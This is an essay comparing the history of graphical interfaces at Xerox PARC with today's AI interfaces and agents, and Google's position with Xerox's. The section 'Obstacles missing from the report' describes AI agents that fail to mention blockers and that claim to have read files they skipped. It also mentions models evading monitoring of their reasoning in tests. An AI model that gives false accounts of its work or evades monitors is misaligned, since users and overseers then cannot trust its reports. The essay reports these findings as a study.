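Myers proposes building AI into the controls that people already use, so that they can combine words and clicks in a single action. He notes that designers had worked out most of these controls by the 1980s and that smartphones changed them only slightly. AI mostly arrived as a chat window next to them.

Myers gives many examples. A user could point roughly at part of a photograph and say "the red cars" to select them, or copy a passage and ask to paste it as bullet points or translated into English. A menu could accept a description of what the user wants to do, then show the command's location and keyboard shortcut so that the user would know the faster method next time. Someone who changed the formatting of a report and then rewrote a paragraph could ask to undo only the formatting. At present, they have to undo the rewriting first.

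These ideas would keep the screen familiar, and they would work the same way in every program if Microsoft, Apple and Google built them into their operating systems. Myers admits that this would give those companies more power. Smart controls would need a lot of information about the user and the program, and users might not be able to turn them off. He says he has heard that the iPhone's keyboard suggests poor completions because Apple lets it have little information about the app someone is typing in.

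People can learn to expect when a Copy command will work or fail, but an AI asked to select "the red cars" may miss one or include a red truck. Myers's paper is a proposal without a user study, so nobody can yet say how often such errors would cancel out the time saved.

### Interfaces made on demand

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, expects a more drastic change. Software has had fixed screens because designing and programming them took a lot of work. In *The Interface of Theseus* (2026), he argues that AI is making programming so fast and cheap that a computer will soon be able to build a new interface for each task and throw it away afterwards.

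His example is someone shopping for a laptop. As the shopper searches, the system builds a page for sorting laptops by the features that matter to them. When the shopper asks about speed, it simulates a favorite game running on two of the laptops side by side. It might also infer from the shopper's habits that the heavier laptop would usually stay at home. To do this, the AI needs to write code quickly and have a lot of information about the user.

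In *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026), Mattias Rost of the University of Gothenburg goes further and imagines a computer with no fixed applications. In one example, someone sketches a garden on a tablet. The AI recognizes the drawing as a garden and writes the code for a slider marked "Season". The tablet runs the code, and the user can move the slider to see the garden in spring or fall. If the user then draws a pond, the AI treats that as another request and offers to add a filter. The user does not have to choose a garden design program or know that one exists.

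This reverses the usual order, in which a programmer provides the tools before anyone asks for them. But the AI has to guess what the user is doing. If the oval in the garden was meant to be a patio, offering a filter is a nuisance. Rost's garden and Bernstein's laptop shop are both imagined examples, although Bernstein cites several research systems that do parts of what he describes.

Some of this has reached ordinary products in a more limited form. Google released the open-source project A2UI in December 2025, and *When the agent draws the screen* (Neely, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a bank's customer asks an AI system to change an address. The AI sends the bank's app a description of a form with a field for the new address and a button to confirm. The app then draws the form using its own approved parts. Because the AI sends only a description, it cannot run its own code inside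 the app or add a type of control that the bank has not approved.

According to Neely, the project's website lists ByteDance, Atlassian, Gemini and Google Cloud among those shipping it. This shows that developers think the method is practical, but not how often customers see a generated form or whether they prefer it to a page a designer made.

A2UI is closer than a specialized program to the general graphical interface Karpathy was missing, because the same description can work on phones, websites and desktop computers. But it only supplies parts and a way to order them. The AI still has to decide which parts a task needs, which is the difficult half of designing an interface.

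### Chat beside the old screens

Most AI products today combine chat with a conventional graphical interface. Myers describes successful examples, including Claude, Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Copilot and Figma's design tools, as mostly chat windows alongside such interfaces. Bernstein adds that chatbots already produce charts and other working objects during a conversation.

Karpathy's favorite example is Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. A programmer can edit the code by hand or ask the AI to change it. When the AI proposes a change, Cursor shows the lines it would remove in red and the lines it would add in green, and the programmer presses a key to accept or reject them. Karpathy could get similar code by pasting his code into ChatGPT, but he would have to search the answer for what had changed. He thinks people take in pictures with much less effort than text, so they can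 check the AI's work faster when it is shown visually.

Butler Lampson made almost the same argument for the Alto. This part of PARC's reasoning seems to apply best to AI. It depends on human eyesight, which has not changed since 1973, and it becomes more important as AI produces more work for people to check. It also supports a narrower forecast than Karpathy's comparison with the 1960s does. People may keep typing or speaking their requests and still want a graphical screen for the results.

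Battelle's claim that the graphical era is ending is harder to support. He bases it on the habits of people in their twenties, who he says find apps boring and complicated, and of enthusiasts who run AI agents on top of existing software, but he gives no figures for either group. He also says that the enthusiasts' systems are messy, often break and are nearly impossible for others to copy. This does not prove him wrong, since early Alto users also put up with difficulties, but it leaves him with a small and unusual sample.

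### The case for screens that stay the same

The main objection to generated interfaces is that people get faster when things on the screen stay where they are. Mark Neely, who advises companies on technology, argues that nobody will want a new interface for work they do all day. He expects generated screens to succeed with occasional forms and one-off questions that nobody has built a screen for.

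Neely offers no data, but a trial at the telephone company NYNEX shows how small delays add up in repetitive work. *GOMS Precise of Project Ernestine* covers four months in which 24 operators used a proposed new workstation and 24 used the existing one. Calls on the new workstation took an average of 0.8 seconds longer, or about 4 percent. Over eight hours of continuous calls, that comes to about 19 minutes per operator. Both workstations had fixed designs, so the trial did not test a screen that keeps changing. But an operator who had to look for a button on every call could easily lose more than 0.8 seconds.

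Microsoft has already tried menus that change. Earlier versions of Office had personalized menus, which were meant to predict the commands each person wanted and show those first. Users complained, and Microsoft eventually went back to showing full menus by default.

Myers and Bernstein explain this failure differently. Myers blames poor predictions and thinks that today's AI could do much better. Bernstein describes complaints that the menus were unpredictable, and better predictions would solve only part of that problem. Even if the predictions were right 19 times out of 20, users would have to read the menu every time in case one was wrong. A fixed menu keeps Print in the same place, so users can learn where it is and choose it without reading the menu.

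Bernstein accepts that interfaces that change break the old design rule of keeping things consistent so that people can use what they have learned. Rost credits fixed applications with making computers easier to learn and predict. In 1991, Butler Cox listed consistency among the main benefits of graphical interfaces, because someone who had learned one program already knew much of the next. Google has released a format for describing a company's design rules so that screens made by AI will match each other. That should help with colors and the look of buttons, but the same button could still appear in different places.

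Bernstein answers that people will put up with a lot from a program that is useful enough. He cites the software writer Joel Spolsky's example of Napster, a music-sharing program that became popular even though it was confusing. The comparison works best where people have no good alternative. Napster's users wanted songs they could not easily get elsewhere, but an accountant with a fast, familiar spreadsheet gains little from a new one each morning.

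Generated screens also create a problem when people have to agree to something. A bank may be legally required to show a fee before a customer confirms a payment, and an AI that arranges the screen might put the fee somewhere inconspicuous or leave it out. Neely advises companies to decide, before they let an AI generate any forms, which steps must always appear.

Generated interfaces would be most useful for jobs that involve several programs, because no single company has built a screen for them. Myers's example is a request to group his flight, hotel and restaurant reservations together. The request is short, but the reservations are usually in separate apps that don't share data. In 1998 he called for programs to open up their data, and other researchers have made similar proposals since. The technical difficulties were serious, but he says companies also wanted to keep the data to themselves.

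## AI agents and the principle that users act for themselves

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using software on the user's behalf. An agent could group Myers's reservations without waiting for companies to share their data. It would open each app, read the screen and copy the details, as he would by hand.

The comparison between PARC and AI is weakest here. As Nielsen observed, typing a command and clicking on an icon are both ways of giving one order at a time. An agent decides on the orders itself. In the Star designers' library comparison, the agent is like the person sent to fetch the book. If it reports that the book is missing, the user has not seen the shelf. The designers wanted users to see for themselves, and in *The Xerox Star* they wrote that nothing happens "behind the user's back".

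### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Researchers were already arguing about delegation in the 1990s. In 1997 Shneiderman, the advocate of direct manipulation, debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences. Maes studied software agents and had founded a company, Firefly, to sell them. They published excerpts from the debates as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

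Maes used "agent" to mean a program that learns one person's habits, takes the initiative and keeps running while that person does something else. Her group's Kasbah system bought and sold second-hand goods. Someone could tell a Kasbah agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept as little as $9, and hold out for a high price for most of two months. About 200 people had tried it.

Shneiderman wanted people to see their information and act on it directly. According to ACM (1997), the computing society behind the second conference, he believed most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders, with a dot for each showing the person's age and how many days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. His team took some odd yellow lines on the chart for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found drug arrests from a single day in one county,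 which officials had processed together. Nobody had been looking for that pattern, and Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

Maes replied that such charts suit trained professionals with orderly data. She said the web was disorderly and constantly changing, and that many of its users could not program a video recorder and did not have time to keep track of everything they needed to. She added that people would sometimes rather have a film recommended to them than adjust sliders to find one.

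She also argued that people don't want to do some jobs themselves, however good the interface is. She would take her car to a mechanic even if it had a perfect interface for repairing the engine. She would learn nothing about cars that way, but she preferred to learn about other things. Shneiderman did want more automation, but his favorite example was a graphical macro, which records a user's own steps and repeats them.

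Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less about control than the title of their debate suggests. Shneiderman said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms may switch off an automatic system if they cannot predict what it will do, even when it would have helped. Maes was willing to give up control over the details, as she did with her mechanic, but she agreed that users must understand an agent and never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he could have written her slide making these points himself. He accepted automation that stays out of sight and behaves predictably, like a car engine that adjusts itself while the pedal keeps working the same way.

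They disagreed more about responsibility. Shneiderman thought that calling software "intelligent" encouraged people to blame the computer for what its programmers or operators had done. Maes thought people should be responsible for their agents, but she didn't think agents were special in this respect. At the second debate she suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was taking pictures with it at the time, and most came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, but he also blamed the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer.

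### What has changed since 1997

Shneiderman's doubts about ordinary language have held up least well. He noted that several commercial programs that let people type questions in English had disappeared, and he expected little from talking assistants such as the one in Apple's Knowledge Navigator video. LLMs have overcome the main technical obstacle, since they can follow requests that no programmer anticipated. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) described a staged OpenAI video in which someone operated a computer by voice. Shneiderman's other objection to speech still stands because it concerns human memory. He said that speaking uses short-term memory that people need for solving problems, while pointing interferes less.

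Agents have also moved beyond the kind of tasks Maes chose. She worked on ones where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, presents an agent for much more consequential work, with demonstrations that include filling in a US income tax form and handling an appointment at a motor vehicle office.

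The yellow lines are a harder case. An LLM agent could analyze the same data and might well report the drug arrests without anyone programming it to look for them. But a user who reads only the agent's summary won't see any pattern it leaves out.

The questions about prediction and responsibility remain open. They matter more now because an agent can do much more work before its user looks at the result.

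### When an agent should act, ask or do nothing

Two years after the debate, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft tried to combine the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which proposed 12 principles for sharing control between a person and an automated assistant. The assistant should be useful enough to justify its presence and consider whether it is a good time to interrupt. People should be able to start it, stop it and correct its work easily. When it is unsure what they want, it should do less but do it correctly.

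Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If a message suggested lunch on Thursday, LookOut could fill in an appointment for the user to check. If it could not identify the day, it displayed the calendar for the whole week. It also waited longer before offering help when a message was long, because people wanted time to read it.

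To choose between doing nothing, asking and acting, LookOut compared their expected values. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of each option is

*p* × (its value if the user wants the action) + (1 − *p*) × (its value if not).

Suppose the options have these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Option | User wants the action | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
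| Ask first | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0.8 |
| Buy a plane ticket | 1 | 0 |

With these numbers, asking becomes better than doing nothing when *p* passes 18 percent. Opening the calendar becomes better than asking at 67 percent, since an unwanted calendar is only a small nuisance. For the ticket, the two options are equal when

0.95*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = *p*,

which gives a *p* of about 95 percent. The agent should therefore ask about the ticket in many cases where it would simply open the calendar.

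Some current agents behave roughly as Horvitz recommended. OpenAI says that Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra can work on other parts of the job while it waits for a reply. If none comes, it can make sensible assumptions but leaves consequential decisions to the user.

Horvitz's rule depends on good estimates. LookOut had to recognize only one kind of goal, and its mistakes did little harm. A general agent has to judge how much harm a wrong click could do in any of thousands of programs. If it is 96 percent sure that the user wants a ticket, it will buy one under the rule, even if it is that sure only because it misread the request.

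### How an agent uses a computer

An agent that operates ordinary software repeats a short cycle:

1. **Read.** The software running the agent takes a picture of the screen and gives it to the AI model, along with the user's goal and a record of earlier steps. Some programs also offer an interface for other software, and the agent can then get the data directly without looking at a screen.
2. **Choose an action.** The model picks the next step, such as clicking on a date field or typing "Boston".
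3. **Act.** The software carries out the click or keystroke.
4. **Check.** The model examines a new picture of the screen. If the date field is still empty, it tries again or finds another way.

The cycle ends when the agent judges that the task is complete, gives up or needs to ask the user something.

Checking matters because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100, and never corrects a mistake, would complete a 100-step task without error only 37 percent of the time.

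Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that when an agent works through the screen, developers don't have to build a special connection to every program. The agent can use the buttons and menus that designers made for people.

FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance* reports that in March 2026 an agent scored higher than people on a leading test of computer control. The September results come from OpenAI.

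| Test and date | Leading result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (tasks on a desktop computer), March 2026 | GPT-5.4: 75.0% | People: 72.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (a newer version), September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% | Claude Opus 5: 70.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 65.7% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on the screen), September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 92.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.9% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks), September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1: 31.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 18.1% |

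The two OSWorld scores are not comparable, because the tests differ and the newer one gives credit for partly finished tasks. OpenAI published no human score for the newer test, so the March result is the only one in the table that shows an agent outperforming people. The contrast between ScreenSpot-Pro and AutomationBench is more informative, because it shows that agents now rarely have trouble finding a button but often fail to complete a long professional task.

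An agent's speed depends on the task. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra could fill out forms and move through web pages "often at superhuman speed". But on OSWorld 2.0, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct manipulation, as Shneiderman defined it, gives feedback within a tenth of a second. Someone who delegates a 40-minute task may not learn until the end that the agent misunderstood the request in the first minute.

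### Booking a trip by hand and by agent

Suppose someone in Chicago needs to attend a meeting in Boston at 10 on Tuesday morning.

| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Enter the cities and dates, then decide about price, times and luggage while looking at the flights | Give the meeting's time and address, a spending limit and any rules about connections, luggage and hotels, or rely on the agent to ask |
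| Watch | See every page in the course of using it | Follow the agent's screen, read its progress notes, or wait for the result |
| Approve | Read the final page and press the purchase button | Check the traveler's name, flights, total price and refund terms before the agent pays |
| Undo | Go back a page at any point before paying; afterwards, cancel under the airline's rules | Change the instructions before the agent pays; afterwards, find out everything it booked and cancel each part |

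The agent saves the most work in the middle of the task, when a person would be comparing flights and retyping the same details on several websites, but the user has to think harder at the start. Someone who asks only for the cheapest flight on Tuesday morning could get one that lands at 9:50. A person scanning the list would skip that flight without having made a rule about it. Maes's $12 album was easier to delegate because a price, a minimum and a deadline covered nearly everything the seller cared about.

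If the user watches every click, the agent saves little time. A better arrangement is to let it search freely but require approval before it pays, because a nonrefundable ticket is harder to undo than a search. Too many approval requests would make this check ineffective, since someone who has pressed "yes" to 20 harmless ones will probably not read the next one carefully.

Even when a user approves only one action, the decision depends on what the agent reports. If one airline's website failed to load, the flight the agent reports as cheapest may only be the cheapest on the other sites. The user needs to know about the failure before agreeing to pay.

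### Obstacles missing from the report

Omissions like this are common enough that AI companies test for them. In November 2026 OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as its users and developers intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

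OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, calls this "blocker deception". The name suggests intent, but a careless summary causes the user the same problem. The remedy is also part of only one product, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model may have to write similar instructions itself.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 agents review collections of code or documents, some of which contained planted defects. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some of the files it was supposed to review. In about four-fifths of those incomplete runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Just over half of all runs therefore ended with a report that did not disclose the skipped files. These runs missed the planted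 defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

Some agents could assign part of the work to helper agents. This let them cover more files but did not fix the misleading reports.

Smyth and colleagues found the gaps by comparing each report with a record of what the agent had done. Users could have the same information if the software running the agent automatically listed which files the agent opened and which it skipped. The traveler could get a list of airline websites that had failed to load. This would restore some of the visibility that the Star's designers wanted, without making users watch every step. The list would not prove that the agent had understood a file, but users could see if the agent had never opened one, even if it claimed to have read them all.

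A record of actions is also safer to rely on than the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

Software can also do part of the supervision. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, and the results were bad in 22.0 percent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Adding Auto-review, which can refuse an agent's proposed actions, reduced these figures to 4.3 and 1.8 percent, a much larger improvement for the older model. Because the tasks were deliberately difficult, the figures do not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

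People still have to deal with whatever the software misses, and their attention is limited. Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) ask in *Symbiotic AI* how many agents one person can supervise and how to represent the agents' work. By a rough calculation, if each agent works for 40 minutes and its result takes five minutes to check, eight agents keep one person fully occupied, and a ninth would help only if that person checked less carefully.

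### Behind the screen or instead of it

Maes made a good case that agents will work behind graphical interfaces. She called agents and direct manipulation complementary, because an agent uses a program much as its owner does and can never predict everything its owner will want. She imagined Shneiderman's film-finding program with an agent that highlighted films the user might like. The user could follow the suggestions or ignore them and browse. Shneiderman came close to the same position, with agents working "below the table" and a direct manipulation interface above it.

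Keeping existing graphical interfaces is also practical for today's agents. Companies already maintain these interfaces for human customers, and an agent that can read them does not need a new connection to each company's computers. People also need somewhere to examine the agent's results, which in some cases could be an interface the AI generates for a single decision, such as a page comparing three flights.

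Franzen reports that OpenAI presents Astra as the start of an era in which people need not click or type unless they want to. The case for replacing screens begins with tedious chores such as filling in forms. Many forms exist only because a program needs information in a particular format and a person has to enter it. Bovo and colleagues give the example of a shop employee who counts the stock and then types the numbers into a spreadsheet. If AI can take the information from a photograph or a conversation, the employee no longer needs to enter it by hand.

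Companies may eventually have a financial reason to drop such screens. If most visitors to an online form are agents, a direct connection between programs would be cheaper to maintain and less likely to fail than a page of buttons. OpenAI is also training agents to use specialized software that they have had less practice with. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes OpenAI's work with a company that makes contract management software. The aim is for agents to learn a business's rules, carry out long procedures and check the result against the original request.

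Both cases are plausible because they apply to different screens. Someone renewing a car registration just wants to finish the form, so agents could replace it with little loss. Someone choosing an apartment learns what they want by looking at maps and photographs, which they couldn't do if they got only a single recommendation. The PARC tradition of showing people their work therefore remains useful for the apartment search.

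The form may still be needed as a backup, because when an agent gets stuck halfway through a renewal, the driver has to see what it has already entered and finish the rest by hand.

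## The forecast that Google would repeat Xerox's failure

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. By July 2023 all eight had left or were leaving, and OpenAI had released the chatbot that made LLMs popular. Many commentators thought Google was repeating Xerox's failure.

*What is happening to Google now is pretty much textbook*, an undated post by a writer on startups, says that Google invented many of the foundations of AI, "yet everyone else is commercializing it," just as Apple and Microsoft built businesses on the foundations of personal computing that PARC invented. The writer considers Google worse off than Xerox because its new competitors also threaten search, its biggest source of money.

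If Google is like Xerox, we would expect its AI products to stay behind its competitors', most people to use those competitors' products, and the competitors to make the money.

### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The transformer began as an attempt to improve Google Translate, according to a July 2023 Bloomberg Opinion column republished by Advisor Perspectives. Earlier language programs read a sentence one word at a time, which was slow and made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. The transformer processes all the words together and calculates how much each word matters to the others, a technique called attention.

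In a sentence about an animal that stayed on one side of a street because "it was too tired," the word "it" means the animal. If "tired" becomes "wide," "it" means the street. Earlier programs struggled with that change. Llion Jones, one of the eight, remembers watching the new program get it right and thinking it was special.

Google published the idea, which let anyone use it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How Google gave the key breakthrough technology for ChatGPT to OpenAI* (2023) quotes the paper's abstract, which reports record translation quality after as little as twelve hours of training on eight graphics chips. Another laboratory could afford to try that, whereas few could have afforded to copy the Alto in 1973.

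Among the eight, Noam Shazeer started Character.ai, Illia Polosukhin a blockchain business and Jakob Uszkoreit a biotechnology firm, while Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar started Essential AI. The authors' companies were together worth about $4.1 billion in mid-2023, a small fraction of Google's value. Google's most serious challenger was OpenAI, which could learn about the transformer by reading the paper.

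Former employees told the column's writer that ideas at Google had to pass through several layers of management. Polosukhin said the company would not move on anything smaller than "a billion-dollar business." By early 2023 BERT, a Google language model based on the transformer, was already helping to answer searches, so the column's description of the transformer as being in "relative hibernation" at Google for years is slightly exaggerated. Google had used its invention to improve an existing business, much as Xerox had its greatest success with the laser printer, which suited its copier business.

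Google had also built a conversational system, LaMDA, which it announced in 2021. But in November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president of research, said it would not be responsible to let people produce text "en masse without any controls." OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* that Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response. Google released that response, a chatbot called Bard, in March 2023.

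The Bloomberg column concluded that "competing firms were the ones to capitalize on its big discovery," but acknowledged that Google might still succeed in the end.

### How the forecast looked from month to month

Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, but did not catch up with its competitors until November 2025. That month, its Gemini 3 model briefly overtook theirs, according to *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026).

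In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of AI models into one score. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) reports that it scored four points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and cost less than half as much to run. The comparison between Google and Xerox looked wrong that month.

By summer the forecast looked right again. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in May that the next major model would arrive in June, but *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that it never came out. In the same month Shazeer left for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his Character.ai team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. In August DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, stepped back from running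 the lab, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years.

On September 29 Pedro Dias, who has worked in search for 20 years and had long expected Google to win, wrote that its "chances of leading in AI are slim." Dias used Microsoft as the precedent instead of Xerox, but the reasoning was similar. Dias argued that Google had cash and distribution but lacked the nerve to build something that might replace search, because search was still so profitable. Dias did not expect the company to collapse.

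Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon the next day. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites reports that some Google employees found the model good at tests but disappointing in real work, though Google disputed the criticism of the model's coding.

On October 27 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index. Argon had tied with GPT-6 Astra four weeks earlier but now trailed it by seven points, probably mostly because of the new tests. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points, one more than the previous leader. People judging the Xerox comparison on those two days could have reached opposite conclusions, although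 Google itself had barely changed.

Google first offered Carbon only to selected users, then opened it to everyone on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had both passed it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Carbon was therefore the top-ranked model for at most a week after its public release.

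Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, was its fourth in seven weeks. It came third in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), and Google was still third at the start of December. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which uses different tests, called Neon an impressive improvement "but still overrated."

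### Users and money

These rankings don't measure how many people use Google's products. Dias was arguing against Google but cites figures from the research firm Comscore that favor it. Among the Americans Comscore tracks, Gemini's share of requests to AI assistants rose from 17 percent in January 2026 to 30 percent in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 percent. Google led the index at the start of that period and had missed its own deadline for a new model by the end. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, the month of the leadership changes.

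ChatGPT was still ahead in June, so the forecast was right that another company would have the most popular product. But Google was a strong second, which Xerox never was in personal computers.

The forecast about money has been less accurate. Google's revenue from search and related products grew 17 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to $63.3 billion. But in the third quarter, advertising revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, was about $1.4 billion below expectations, and free cash flow was about minus $9 billion after more than $51 billion of capital spending. Huxiu's report on Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) adds that the shares fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading on the day Carbon took first place. Investors had reason to ask whether Google was spending too much to catch up, but a missed sales forecast does not mean that Google has lost the search business.

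### Which of Xerox's problems Google had

Google's research was far from its products, as Xerox's was. Google Brain was in California and DeepMind in London, and their researchers stayed on separate continents after the merger. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said this complicated decisions and frustrated staff in both places. By August 2026 Google had moved most of Gemini's leaders to its California headquarters. Gemini 4 appeared eight weeks after the August reshuffle, but Pichai had been discussing it before then, so the reshuffle probably contributed little to it.

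Both companies also lost important researchers, though Google could afford to buy one of them back, at least for a while.

A chatbot can replace a search, along with the advertisements beside the results, whereas a personal computer did not replace a copier. Xerox's managers neglected computers partly because they were busy defending copiers. Google had a stronger reason to hold back, since chatbots threatened its main business, but for the same reason it could not ignore ChatGPT. In 2023 Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, thought ChatGPT was too inaccurate and too expensive to endanger search. Later models were much better, but search revenue still grew, partly because Google put AI answers into its own results.

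Google had a much better way to reach customers than Xerox did. Xerox's sales force leased large machines to large organizations and had little experience selling to people who wanted a cheap computer. Google already had the Chrome browser, the Android phone system and its search page, so it could offer Gemini to people without selling them anything new.

Hardware held Xerox back because the Star needed an expensive workstation on every desk. Gemini runs in data centers, and people reach it from phones and laptops they already own. Google also designs its own AI chips, but it doesn't have enough of them. Its cloud business rents them to other companies, and Reuters reported disputes between that business and DeepMind over who should get them. Dias relays a report that Anthropic has committed to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips over five years. Dias thinks this shows that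 Google prefers safe revenue to a risky attempt to lead. The commitment also means that Google earns a great deal when a competitor succeeds, whereas Xerox charged 3Com almost nothing for the Ethernet patents.

The largest difference may be how quickly a company can recover from a mistake. Xerox took four years to replace the Star's software, and by then it was too late. Google released Bard about four months after ChatGPT, although Bard did not catch up with it. Someone who prefers the latest Gemini can open it in a browser without replacing a computer or learning new commands.

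Google's competitors have the same advantage. In *We Have No Moat*, a leaked memo that SemiAnalysis published, a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection against competitors. SemiAnalysis disagreed. The rankings from autumn 2026, at least, support the memo, since Carbon lost first place within three weeks. Users may be slower to switch, especially once an assistant has their files and information about their habits.

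Google therefore shared Xerox's organizational problems, but not the commercial ones that did most to limit the Star's sales. The comparison helped explain why Google did not release a chatbot like ChatGPT before OpenAI did, but it was a poor guide to what Google would do afterwards.

### Who chooses the standard interface

A company with widely used products can make its own interface the standard even if someone else has a better one, as Microsoft did with Windows.

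Google is in a similar position with AI. It added AI to search by placing written answers above the usual links and a conversational "AI Mode" beside them. Dias says that advertisements are moving into both. Pichai says AI Mode has passed a billion users. Many of them may never have compared chatbots, so they may learn Google's design first. Google could spread Myers's smart controls or screens made with A2UI in the same way, whether or not Gemini ranks first on an index at the time.

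Google's choice will also depend on how it makes money. An agent that compares prices and books a trip may never show its user a page of results with advertisements to click. Dias expects this to make Google reluctant to build such agents. The evidence so far is mixed. Carbon ranked first on one test of agents doing professional work, which shows that Google is developing the technology. But an agent for office workers costs Google little search revenue, and the company could sell one while still showing ordinary searchers a page of links and advertisements.

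Controlling the software people use does not guarantee that they will accept the products promoted through it. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023, before Google released Bard, and could promote Bing through Windows and its Edge browser. Three and a half years later, Bing had 4.5 percent of the world's searches.

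## How long the change took then, and how fast AI is spreading

The first Alto ran in 1973, but most American homes did not have a computer until 2000, 27 years later. Generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video on request, has spread faster. Most working-age Americans were using it by the spring of 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release in 2022.

### Counting the years from the Alto

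In October 1984, nine months after the Macintosh went on sale, the US Census Bureau first asked Americans whether they had a computer at home. The percentages below come from the bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010). The bureau did not ask in 1990 or 1995, so the figures for those years are estimates assuming steady growth between the nearest surveys.

| Year | Event | Years since the Alto | US homes with a computer |
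|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | First Alto | 0 | No data |
| 1981 | Star | 8 | No data |
| 1984 | Macintosh | 11 | 8.2% |
| 1990 | Windows 3.0 | 17 | About 16% |
| 1995 | Windows 95 | 22 | About 29% |
| 2000 | First survey to find a computer in most homes | 27 | 51.0% |

These figures include computers without a graphical interface, so even fewer homes had a graphical interface in the early years. In 1989, when 15 percent of homes had a computer, about 37 percent of employed adults already used one at work, according to census data quoted in *Access and Use Issues*.

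The length of the delay depends on where one starts and stops counting:

- From Sketchpad (1963) to a computer in half of American homes (2000) took 37 years.
- From the first Alto (1973) to Windows 3.0 (1990), which brought graphical interfaces to large numbers of ordinary PCs, took 17 years.
- From the Macintosh (1984) to Windows 95 (1995) took 11 years.

People could quote the 37 years to argue that AI will spread slowly, or the 11 to argue that it will spread quickly. A fair comparison needs matching points in both histories. Counting computers from Sketchpad and AI from ChatGPT would compare a doctoral project with a finished product.

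### Asking the 1984 questions again

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes the comparison more exact by copying the questions about computers from a 1984 government survey. That survey asked employed people, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The new one asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and also asked about use outside work.

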